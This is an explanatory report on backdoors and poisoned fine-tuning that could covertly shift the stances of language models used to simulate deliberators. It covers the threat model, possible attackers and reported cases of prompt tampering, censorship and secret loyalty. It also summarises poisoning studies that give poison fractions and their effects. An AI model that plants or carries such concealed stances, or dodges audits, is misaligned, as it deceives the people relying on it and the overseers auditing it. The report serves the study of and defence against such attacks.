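# Hidden backdoors and poisoned fine-tuning in models used to simulate deliberators

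## Simulated deliberators and how they are built

A simulated deliberator is a language model made to speak and judge as a particular person, or kind of person, in a discussion. Researchers use groups of them to imitate opinion surveys, debates and citizens' assemblies. One model usually generates the words of the whole group, so someone who can influence its training might be able to bias the group's conclusions on one chosen question without users noticing. Whether this would work depends a good deal on which of several quite different methods researchers use to build the simulated people.

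### Why anyone wants simulated people

Part of the appeal of simulated deliberators is their lower cost. A deliberative poll asks a sample of the public for its opinions, gives the participants balanced information and time to argue, and then asks again. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) note in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that the expense limits how often these polls can be held and how large they can be. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes a shortcut in which researchers give a language model 10,000 demographic personas, show the personas balanced policy arguments, and measure how their opinions change.

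A more ambitious use comes from moral philosophy, where Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity puts off irreversible decisions and works out what is worth aiming for. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes it as "a stable state of the world where we are safe from calamity" and where people debate the nature of the good life. He has at times imagined ten billion people working on the question for ten thousand years, though he now treats the long reflection as one proposal among several for a good intermediate stage. Ord also puts safety first. According to a review of his 2020 book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wants humanity to reflect only after it is secure from existential risk.

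A decision that is due soon can't wait for ten thousand years of debate. Brain emulations, which are detailed computer copies of particular human brains, might in theory do the thinking much faster, but nobody knows how to make one of a human being. Language models prompted to talk like people are far cruder, but they already exist. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) presented them as a way to build towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an older term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. MacAskill more cautiously suggested that AI systems produce arguments and people judge what is right and wrong, at least at first. Simulated deliberators supply both the arguments and the judgement, and the judgement is what an attacker would want to tamper with.

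### Weights, training and prompts

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The function's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This gives the model its ability to imitate people. The text comes from a huge number of authors with conflicting views, and to predict them all well, the model has to capture how both a retired farmer and a law student write.

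Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant with a steady character, its default persona. This seems to make the model's simulations of people less realistic. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites work by Binz and colleagues in which training after pretraining made models from several families behave less like human participants.

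A persona prompt, by contrast, changes none of the weights. It is ordinary text, placed before the question, that tells the model whom to simulate. Anyone who runs a simulation can read its persona prompts in full, but no one can read a stance directly from several billion weights.

### Making a model speak as someone

The easiest way to simulate a deliberator is with a demographic prompt. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested a minimal version in which the model reads a line such as "You are Male" and then the survey question. They ran thirty copies for each demographic group, had each copy give a percentage for every answer option, and averaged the results. Personas that they distilled from strangers' film reviews or shopping histories generally did no better. But a demographic prompt simulates a type of person rather than an individual,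 because two people with the same age, sex and schooling get the same prompt.

To simulate an individual, researchers fill the prompt with things that a real person has said. That can be a whole interview transcript, the person's past survey answers, or a written summary of those answers. The form affects accuracy somewhat. Using data from a long-running German household panel, Kinzinger and Hartmann found that the raw record of questions and answers gave more accurate simulations than a narrative summary in all three models they tried, when the prompt held everything known about the person. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) simulates a citizens' assembly with personas based on the answers that real assembly members gave before deliberating. The researchers sorted these answers into five clusters per topic, and a language model turned each cluster into a short profile of values. To check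 that the profile preserved the meaning, they had a second model reconstruct the original considerations from it.

The remaining method is to fine-tune a model on human responses, so that its weights encode how people answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one such effort by Kolluri and colleagues, which used 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, fine-tuned a model on more than 12 million published answer distributions, each recording how one population group in one of about 40 countries answered one question. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, the model got the direction of group differences right 84% of the time, against 77% for a conventional statistical model. Imam does not disclose the data sources or training details, and keeps the weights proprietary. This is normal for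 a commercial product, but it means customers cannot verify the training.

### How close a simulated person comes

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; heavily revised November 2026) is the best-known test. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, and an automated voice interviewer talked with each of them about their lives for about two hours. Participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality test, five economic games played for real money and five short experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. For each participant, the researchers put some record of the person into a prompt, asked the model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version) the survey questions, and counted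 how often its answer matched the person's. They removed 27 survey items that were too similar to the interviewer's questions, and when a prompt included a person's survey answers, they left out the answer the model had to predict.

| Source of the answer | Share matching the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Prompt with survey answers | 69.3% |
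| Prompt with interview | 69.4% |
| Prompt with both | 72.8% |
| Smaller open model, fine-tuned and given both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People do not always give the same answer twice, so it seems unfair to expect a simulation to match all of their answers. Earlier versions of the study therefore reported a normalised accuracy, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's consistency over the two weeks. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the simulation matches 68%, the normalised score is 0.85. Kinzinger and Hartmann report earlier General Social Survey scores of 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with both the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone.

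The common claim that language models can copy a person with 85% accuracy comes from these figures, which make the method look better than it is. Giving everybody the most common answer to each question gets a normalised score of roughly 0.75 on the revised figures. The useful range therefore runs from about 0.75 to 1, and a demographic prompt scores at the bottom of it. The interview adds around nine percentage points of raw accuracy. It does not need to be long, since removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points.

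Normalised accuracy also leaves out several things a deliberator has to do. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it measures fidelity on questionnaires and set tasks, without testing conversation or following anyone over time. A deliberator has to hear an argument and respond to it as the real person would. The closest evidence on this in Park and colleagues' data comes from the five experiments, where participants read something and the researchers measured the effect. The simulated people overreacted, with a median effect 8.2 times the human one with demographic prompts and 4.9 times with the richest prompts, although the simulations ranked the five effects in nearly the right order. There were only five experiments, and none was a political discussion, but the result is a reason to be wary of large swings of opinion among simulated people.

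In the same study, Park and colleagues ran the model with no information about the person, a comparison that bears more directly on planted stances. Simulations built from demographics agreed with this generic version 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. When the prompt included interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic version 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Richer prompts therefore reduce the underlying model's influence on the answers but don't eliminate it.

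Results from other recent tests of individual simulation are less encouraging. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that has surveyed the same households for years. They built each persona from a person's older answers and tested it on newer ones. On the panel's core questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no information about the respondent, and 53.1% when given a profile plus the most relevant past answers. The best setup with any model reached 53.6%. The personas were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers to a question, which helps if one only needs aggregate results.

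Kinzinger and Hartmann report a much higher best figure, 78.8%, but they give partial credit for near misses, so answering 6 where the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. Their correlation of 0.59 is more informative because it measures how well the simulations reproduce who scores higher than whom. They also report a test by Peng and colleagues, on a different dataset, in which simulations given a full individual profile scored 0.748, those given fourteen demographic facts scored 0.746, and those given an empty persona scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. If that result is typical, much of what looks like a simulated individual is the model's general estimate of how people answer.

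### A simulated deliberation, step by step

Designs vary, but Jang and colleagues' study is recent and shows the usual sequence well.

1. **Build the personas.** They took 640 profiles of fictional Koreans, balanced on sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story.
2. **Record private stances.** Each simulated citizen chose between two positions on eight policy questions. The positions appeared in random order, with no labels and no neutral option, because language models are sensitive to such details of presentation.
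3. **Exchange arguments.** Six simulated citizens shared a room, three starting on each side. In every round each one received the full transcript so far and added one contribution, for three rounds.
4. **Record the stances again.** After each round the researchers repeated the private question. They kept the answers out of the transcript, so that no simulated citizen could see how another had voted.
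5. **Aggregate.** The share choosing each position, before and after, is the result that a policymaker would read.

Between 35 and 50% of the simulated citizens changed sides over the three rounds. This does not show that they persuaded one another, and Jang and colleagues found that their starting opinions matched those of real Koreans poorly. Some designs drop the third step and show every persona the same balanced arguments; *Before You Poll with LLMs* did this with 526 personas and 72 questions. Others add instructions on how to behave, such as one version of the prompts in *The Deliberative Deficit*, which tells the model to be respectful, give reasons and direct its arguments towards the common good.

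Jang and colleagues repeated their study with six different models, but used one model per run. This is the usual arrangement, and a sensible one if the aim is to compare models. It does mean that the people in the room share more than people ever do. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $c_i$ for the persona prompt of citizen $i$, and $h$ for the question together with whatever discussion has gone before. Every stance is then a draw from

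$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid c_i, h).$$

Each citizen has a different prompt $c_i$, but all citizens share the same model parameters $\theta$. A change to $\theta$ can therefore affect every citizen at once, along with the arguments they hear from each other.

### Six hundred citizens and one question

Suppose a public commission wants to know whether the interests of future people should count as much as those of people alive today. It builds 600 simulated citizens from one underlying model, divides them into 100 groups of six to debate the question, and then asks each for a private yes or no. If the model has not been tampered with, 330 (55%) say yes and 270 say no.

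Suppose the model has a planted stance shift, a concealed change in its stances on this question that someone deliberately trained into it, and that this moves the result ten points towards no. The commission gets 270 yes and 330 no. The majority has reversed because sixty answers changed, fewer than one in five of the original yes votes. No individual citizen has to sound odd, because plenty of reasonable people would answer no.

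The usual statistics would not help the commission either. If the 600 answers were independent draws, the margin of error would be about four points, so 45% would look like a safe majority for no. But that margin covers only chance variation in which citizens were sampled. Simulating 60,000 citizens instead of 600 would cut it to less than half a point, and the result would still be 45%.

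## What a planted stance shift is, and who could plant one

The commission's 45% could be an honest result, and the figure alone can't show whether it is. To call it a planted stance shift, someone has to say what the result would have been without the suspected tampering and show that somebody caused the difference on purpose.

### The definition

Take one stance $s$, such as "yes". Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the persona prompt, and $d$ everything else in the model's input, including the discussion so far. The shift is the gap between how likely the suspect model is to give that stance and how likely a clean reference is to give it:

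$$\Delta_s(q, c, d) = p_\theta(s \mid c, q, d) - p_{\text{ref}}(s \mid c, q, d).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the suspect model's weights. The clean reference is a model or human sample that the auditor knows or assumes to be free of the shift. The average $\Delta$ for "yes" across the commission's 600 citizens is −0.10. This could mean that every citizen is ten points less likely to say yes, or that half of them are twenty points less likely and the rest are unaffected.

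The formula compares both models on the same transcript, but in a real run the model also writes the transcript. A model could have a $\Delta$ of zero on any given transcript and still shift the group's stance by writing weaker arguments for one side. So a full comparison needs whole runs in which each model writes its own transcript.

A shift is planted if someone deliberately trained the model to produce it, they concealed this from the people who rely on the model, and the shift appears only on chosen questions or in chosen contexts, with $\Delta$ close to zero elsewhere. The last condition is mostly about detection, since ordinary tests of political bias would probably detect a model that leaned the same way on everything.

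Measuring $\Delta$ is fairly easy. With 600 independent private answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is about three points, so a ten-point shift would be clear if the auditor asked the right question and had a clean reference. Intent and concealment are facts about people, so no statistic computed from the model can establish them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates this limit. China-sensitive political topics stood out from every other group of topics inside a Qwen2.5 model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper calls the behaviour deliberately installed but concedes that the experiment alone supports a narrower claim than one about intent.

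### Compared with what?

The version of a model from before the suspect training is an obvious but imperfect reference, because it has leanings too and ordinary training changes them. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) simulated a US presidential vote with 18 language models and found that the models preferred the Democratic nominee. The lean was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in their pretrained versions, so an auditor who used the pretrained version as the reference would find a political shift in many ordinary assistants. Outsiders also usually can't get the earlier version of a closed model.

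Other companies' models are easier to get, but they can disagree sharply with each other. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports a test by Convovo, a research studio, with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. The researchers required the models to name a single candidate in each of almost 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten. Comparing them would show a very large shift, but whether it appeared as Grok's shift to the right or GPT's shift to the left would depend on which model was treated as the clean reference.

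Comparing one model with several others seems safer, but it can't detect a tilt that all of them share. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, use this method on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They call censorship "local" when R1 restricts a topic that a set of reference models will discuss, and "global" when they all restrict it. The results depend heavily on which reference models are chosen. When the researchers checked an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them. They concluded that many of the prompts were unsafe requests that happened to mention China, which seems right for these prompts.

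Using a human panel as the reference avoids this problem but creates another, because training can move a model closer to the public's view. If 70% of a model's simulated citizens say yes before some extra training and 55% say yes afterwards, and 55% of a human panel also says yes, the training has moved the model fifteen points and brought it in line with the panel. Whether that counts as a shift depends on what one wants to know. The earlier version of the model is the better reference for finding out whether someone tampered with it, but the commission wants to know what people would conclude, so it needs the human panel. Neither comparison requires a neutral model, and there doesn't seem to be one.

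### What else can move a model's stances

Most political lean in language models can probably be explained without anyone having planted it. Some comes from the text they learn from, which can be a product of political control. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of a large open training dataset for text matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then trained a small open model further on a few thousand scripted articles. When it was prompted in Chinese, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The researchers compare this to data poisoning but point out that it doesn't require intent, and they believe the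 influence so far has been unintentional. A state that published the same articles in order to change the models would be planting a shift, even if the models' answers were identical.

Updates also move stances by accident. For example, retraining a model to write better code may change its politics. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models on a near-daily schedule from July to November 2024, partly to follow their behaviour across such updates. Anyone who compares a suspect model with an earlier version needs to know roughly how much stances drift when nobody is trying to move them.

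Some developers set values openly by publishing a model specification, a document describing how they want their models to behave, and training towards it. These values are deliberate and may be quite narrow, but a reader can look them up. If the specification promises even-handedness and the developer secretly trains the model to favour a particular conclusion, the specification does not excuse that training.

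Instructions added at run time don't change the model's weights. Companies usually place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's text. In the formula it belongs to $d$. Someone who can read it can remove it and ask again, but outsiders often can't. In the Convovo test, a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or word fragments) that the researchers couldn't see or remove. A hidden instruction and a trained-in stance can then produce the same answers. The surest way to tell them apart is to run the model on one's own computer with no added text, which is possible only if the developer has released the weights.

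A secret loyalty is closer to a planted stance shift. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, use the term for a model that covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group. They define their narrow version much as a planted stance shift is defined above, as a rise in the probability of certain outputs, relative to a baseline model, that occurs only under a chosen condition. But a loyal model might argue either side of a question, depending on which side helps its principal at the time, while a planted stance shift favours one conclusion. Nobody has to profit from a planted stance shift either. For example, someone could plant one out of concern for future generations, with no personal gain.

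### Cases on record

Grok has the best-documented history of political tampering, mostly through changes to its prompt. In February 2025, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed the change without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the prompt, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its system prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler. According to Engadget's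 *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said a code update had brought back obsolete instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

These accounts come from xAI itself, but an outside test broadly supports them. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. A business version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the shift came mainly from the run-time instructions. The instructions were also imprecise, since the newspaper found that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences*, 2025).

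One episode probably did involve the weights. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it often searched for Musk's statements on the subject, although no official instruction required this. xAI changed the prompt and added that "a fix to the underlying model" was coming, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025). xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own and tried to align itself with the company. The behaviour resembles a loyalty, although users could see the searches, and there is no good evidence that anyone planted it.

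By October 2026, Convovo had repeated 30 of its races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times and a Republican once, and declined five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface with a prompt that forced a choice, and that ChatGPT is objective by default. Parikh's conclusion and OpenAI's reply could both be true, and a preference in the weights may be an accident of training, as Potter and colleagues' results suggest.

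The Chinese models are the clearest examples of political behaviour that developers trained in on purpose. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. Bias inherited from the training text can't easily explain the whole gap, since one would then expect the language of the question to matter most, and it mattered much less than where the developer was based. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that an observational comparison does not prove that regulation caused the censorship.

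Some of this happens outside the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes replies that DeepSeek's online service blocked with an error message from answers in which the model left things out. But Naseh and colleagues found that R1 censors its answers even when users run it privately, so a filter on a company's server can't be the cause. On about 10,000 prompts that triggered local censorship, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering, and in 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing.

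Censored models often retain the knowledge they withhold. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models frequently made false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, altered the internal activity of four models and got accurate answers from three, which is direct evidence that the censorship is a learned behaviour. These results don't show that there is a neutral model beneath the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask nor the model's essence, and notes that independent groups have removed much of it by further training.

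None of these cases involved simulated deliberators, and Casademunt and colleagues tested mostly factual claims. A false statement about Tiananmen Square can be checked against the historical record, but there is no comparable record for whether future people matter as much as present ones.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of essays for and against giving full weight to future people. A pilot has shown that this training will lower the share of yes answers by ten points, perhaps because the essays against are better written. The developer truthfully tells the public that the data was balanced. Is the shift planted?

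It would be too easy to say that the developer knew, and therefore intended it.

 

Developers foresee many side effects of training that they don't want, so a better test of intent is whether the developer would have kept the same essays if the pilot had shown a ten-point move the other way. If not, the developer chose them for the direction of the shift, and the shift was deliberate even though no single essay was dishonest. Probably only people inside the company know the answer. Either way, the developer has withheld the one number that users needed, and the word "balanced" discourages them from asking for it. Publishing the pilot result would fix this.

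The second developer sincerely believes that future people count fully, and secretly trains the model to agree. It could argue that every developer puts some values into its models, and that it's better to put in true ones on purpose than false ones by accident. This is a reasonable case for training a moral view into the default persona, though not for hiding it. The argument is much weaker for simulated deliberators, because they are supposed to represent somebody else. The commission asked what its citizens would conclude and got the developer's opinion from 600 simulated citizens. The developer's sincerity doesn't help the commission either, since people who are sincerely wrong feel just as sure.

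Censorship required by law is harder to classify. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they offer many services to the public, as Pan and Xu describe. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the compulsory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The training is deliberate and aimed at particular topics, but the law is public, so whether the shift is concealed depends on what the user sees. A refusal shows that the topic is restricted. In one model family that Frank studied, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while scores for slanted answers rose to the top of the scale. (A language model did the scoring, and Frank treats the scores as rough rankings.) Someone abroad who builds simulated citizens on such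 a model may never have heard of the rules, and its answers would not alert them, so for that person the shift is concealed. The state that compels the company bears much of the blame, but the effect on the deliberation is the same.

A planted shift does harm even when it leads to the right answer, because the commission ran the deliberation to get evidence about a question it couldn't answer. Suppose an honest simulation would favour the correct side 80% of the time, whichever side that is. A majority for no would then be four times as likely if no is correct as if yes is correct, so a commission that began undecided should end up 80% confident in no. If the model has a shift large enough to guarantee a majority for no, that majority is equally likely in both cases, and the commission will be 80% confident when it should have stayed at 50%. Its answer is right by luck, and whoever planted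 the shift can use the same method on the next question.

### Is open steering any better?

A sceptic could reply that this overstates the importance of secrecy, because a company that steers its model openly does the same damage and gets credit for honesty. Announcing a ten-point shift does not make it smaller. Few people read model specifications, and users can't escape by choosing another model if every good one comes with somebody's values.

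The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) addressed a similar problem in July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a company can avoid this without steering any less if it discloses, repeatedly and conspicuously, that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for or expect. The proposal also assumes that users expect truth and accuracy, which gives little guidance on moral questions where people disagree about what is true.

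The sceptic is right that the commission's 45% would still be worthless as a measure of what citizens think even if the developer disclosed the shift. But the commission could then throw the figure away, use another model, or ask the developer for an untouched version and compare the two. It wouldn't know to do any of this if the steering were covert, which is why concealment belongs in the definition. The disclosure has to be specific enough to act on. The commission would know to look elsewhere if the developer said "we trained this model to give less weight to future people", but it would learn almost nothing from "our model reflects our values".

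### Who could do it

Planting a shift requires influence over what a model learns, and several parties besides the developer have some.

| Who | Access needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of the data and training, which it already has | Staff who know about it |
| Insider | Ability to change training data or code without review | Colleagues' checks |
| Data contractor | A job writing or rating training examples | The developer's quality checks |
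| Web publisher | Pages that developers collect for pretraining | No control over what developers keep |
| Distributor of fine-tuned models | A downloadable model and the means to train it further | Persuading people to use that copy |
| Supplier of persona data | Records that researchers use to build simulated people | Researchers can read the records |

Most research on backdoors assumes that an outsider slips bad examples into the developer's data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that the developer may be the attacker when the aim is to sway opinion. Such a developer doesn't need to keep the fraction of poisoned examples low, because it isn't hiding them from anyone who checks the data. The same is true of a distributor who fine-tunes an open model and uploads it to a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. People who download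 the model can see little of where it came from and tend to judge it by benchmark scores, which a shift on one moral question probably wouldn't change.

An insider has less freedom. The Grok episodes show that staff at a major company could get around its review of prompt changes, but users noticed quickly and xAI could restore the old text. Changing the training data is more difficult because many people work on a training run and the run leaves records. Such a change would also be much harder to spot, and undoing it could mean retraining the model.

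Outsiders who publish text for web scraping need no access to the company. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. Changing a model's stance on a contested question may well take more documents, since they compete with everything else written about it. States have an advantage because other people copy their material. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site.

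A data contractor that supplies far less than 1% of the whole training set may still write nearly all of the examples on one subject, for instance if a developer hires a single firm to write its fine-tuning examples on obligations to future people.

If researchers put persona data into prompts, a dishonest supplier can make the simulated citizens unrepresentative, but the model's weights don't change and anyone can inspect the profiles. This is tampering with the sample, which falls outside the definition of a planted stance shift. If a company instead fine-tunes a model on the data, as Imam did with millions of survey results from undisclosed sources, a distortion in the records becomes part of the weights and can affect even simulated citizens whose own profiles are accurate.

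## Training a model to take a side on one question

Access to a model's training helps an attacker only if training can change the model's position on the question they care about. Researchers have tried to do this since 2021, mostly with small models and with subjects such as politicians and companies. They have clearly changed how models talk about a subject, but it is much less clear that they have changed what models conclude about it.

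A backdoor can produce a fixed output, a change of tone or a reasoned change of conclusion. With a fixed output, the model gives the same response whenever the trigger appears. The commission would probably notice if all 600 of its simulated citizens answered no. A change of tone makes the same content warmer or colder, so a model might describe duties to future people as a burden and still answer yes. In a reasoned change of conclusion, the model weighs the considerations and reaches the opposite conclusion, with arguments that suit the person it is simulating. A convincing ten-point shift requires something close to this, because the simulated citizens have to defend their views to each other.

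### Spinning a summary

*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) describes a backdoor that exploits the fact that many language tasks have no single right answer. For example, two accurate summaries of an article can leave readers with different impressions. A "spun" model picks an acceptable output that suits the attacker, but only when a chosen word appears in the input. Earlier backdoors instead made a model produce something wrong, such as a mistranslation.

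They trained a summarising model with 140 million weights to be positive whenever the trigger appeared. A separate classifier rated 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive. For the spun model, it rated 65.3% as positive with the trigger and 40.3% without it. The spun model's summaries scored almost as well as before on overlap with human-written ones, the usual measure of quality. One test article described the huge heaps of mining waste around the Scottish town of Livingston. The spun model's summary reported strong optimism about the town's future and wrongly placed it on the banks of the River Clyde.

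The classifier that produced these figures had also guided the training, so they may overstate what a reader would notice. The effect ranged from 24 points on BBC news to 2.5 points on a larger collection from 38 publishers. Among patent summaries that didn't contain the trigger, the tampering lowered the share of positive ones from 83.6% to 44.3%, which anyone comparing the model with the original would see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately left out propaganda that works by argument, which is the kind that matters most in a deliberation.

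### A subject as the trigger

*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor triggered by any question about a chosen subject. For example, the model might answer every question about Joe Biden as if someone had added an instruction to describe him negatively. The instruction isn't in the prompt, so reading the prompt won't reveal the backdoor.

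The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca, an early open assistant, after replacing a few of them with slanted ones. They asked 200 new questions on each subject and had ChatGPT label the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The model trained without slanted examples gave no negative answers about Biden. With 52 slanted examples, or 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers were negative. The share was 26% with half as many slanted examples and 44.5% with 520. The effect levelled off partly because some questions, such as which president Biden had served under, could not be answered negatively.

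Training on 520 slanted examples hardly changed the model's answers on comparable subjects or the quality of its answers to general questions. Its answers about Biden fell in quality from 7.3 to 5.3 out of ten, apparently because GPT-4, which graded them, penalised the bias. The researchers themselves found the bias hard to spot without looking things up.

Training also worked better than putting the instruction openly in the prompt. With the instruction in its prompt, the clean model gave negative answers about Biden only 11% of the time. This may just mean that Alpaca was bad at following instructions. The stronger model that wrote the slanted examples reached 44% when given the instruction openly, almost exactly the same as the trained Alpaca. Alpaca seems to have copied the stronger model's biased answers quite closely.

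As a defence, discarding low-quality training examples removed much of the effect in most cases, but asking the trained model to avoid bias did almost nothing.

### Training on one side's opinions

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, came closer to changing stances. Their dataset, IdeoInst, has about 6,000 questions on six political subjects, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side of one subject. GPT-4 then labelled the models' new answers as left, neutral or right, which gave a score of

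$$S = \text{share right} - \text{share left},$$

running from −1 to +1.

Training Llama-2 on just 1,000 examples changed its scores by very large amounts. On the economy and inequality, its score went from −0.66 to −1.00 after training on left-leaning answers, and to +0.88 after training on right-leaning ones. On immigration, it went from −0.02 to −0.99 with left-leaning answers and to +0.88 with right-leaning ones.

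The models might only have picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan. To test this, the researchers gave them the 62 questions of the Political Compass, a public questionnaire with its own scoring method. The models' scores on it had also shifted in the direction of their training.

Training on one subject also moved the models on others. GPT-3.5's score on science went from −0.52 to +0.34 after training on right-leaning answers about race. This spread makes it harder to plant a narrow shift unnoticed, because an ordinary test of political bias would pick it up. A follow-up study, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), traced the spread to neurons (single units inside the network) that encode political stance in general. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spread by only 20%.

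Left-leaning training on any other subject lowered Llama-2's immigration score by more than 0.7, while right-leaning training on other subjects raised it by at most 0.24. So a model that looks neutral on a question may still be much easier to push one way than the other.

Yan and colleagues probably saw so little spread because their models learned to dislike one politician, which implies little about anything else. Dilution with clean data can't be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues still found large shifts on untrained subjects when partisan answers made up only about 2% of the data. People's views on race, guns and taxes tend to go together, and a model trained on their writing will have learned this. The moral weight of future people isn't so clearly tied to other issues, which might make a model's view on it easier to shift alone. It is related to climate policy and public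 debt, though, so a clumsy attempt might be noticeable in the model's answers on those subjects.

### The developer as attacker

Das and colleagues treat the developer as the attacker. They ran over 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7B, and took their subjects (abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI) and test questions from Yan and colleagues. The poison fraction ranged from 5% to 100%. GPT-5-nano scored each answer for negativity from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the score by ten. The untouched model scored 0.13.

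They compared five training methods, two that used particular words as triggers and three that used the subject itself. The averages below cover all subjects and poison fractions. A range means that two versions of the training data gave different averages.

| Training method | Trigger | Negativity after negative training | Negativity after positive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.13 |
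| Two word-based methods | Words | 0.17–0.22 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Subject | 0.37–0.48 | 0.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Subject | 0.21 | 0.13–0.14 |
| Preference training (learning to favour one of two answers) | Subject | 0.26–0.29 | 0.15 |

Negative bias was fairly easy to train. Preference training on Biden produced the highest score of all, 0.61, but the model's result on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing. Virtual prompt injection reached 0.53 with no loss on the same test. Das and colleagues conclude that subject triggers are generally better than word triggers for negative bias. The averages suggest that this advantage depends heavily on virtual prompt injection, which was also the only method trained on answers written by GPT-4. Plain fine-tuning did no better than the word-based methods.

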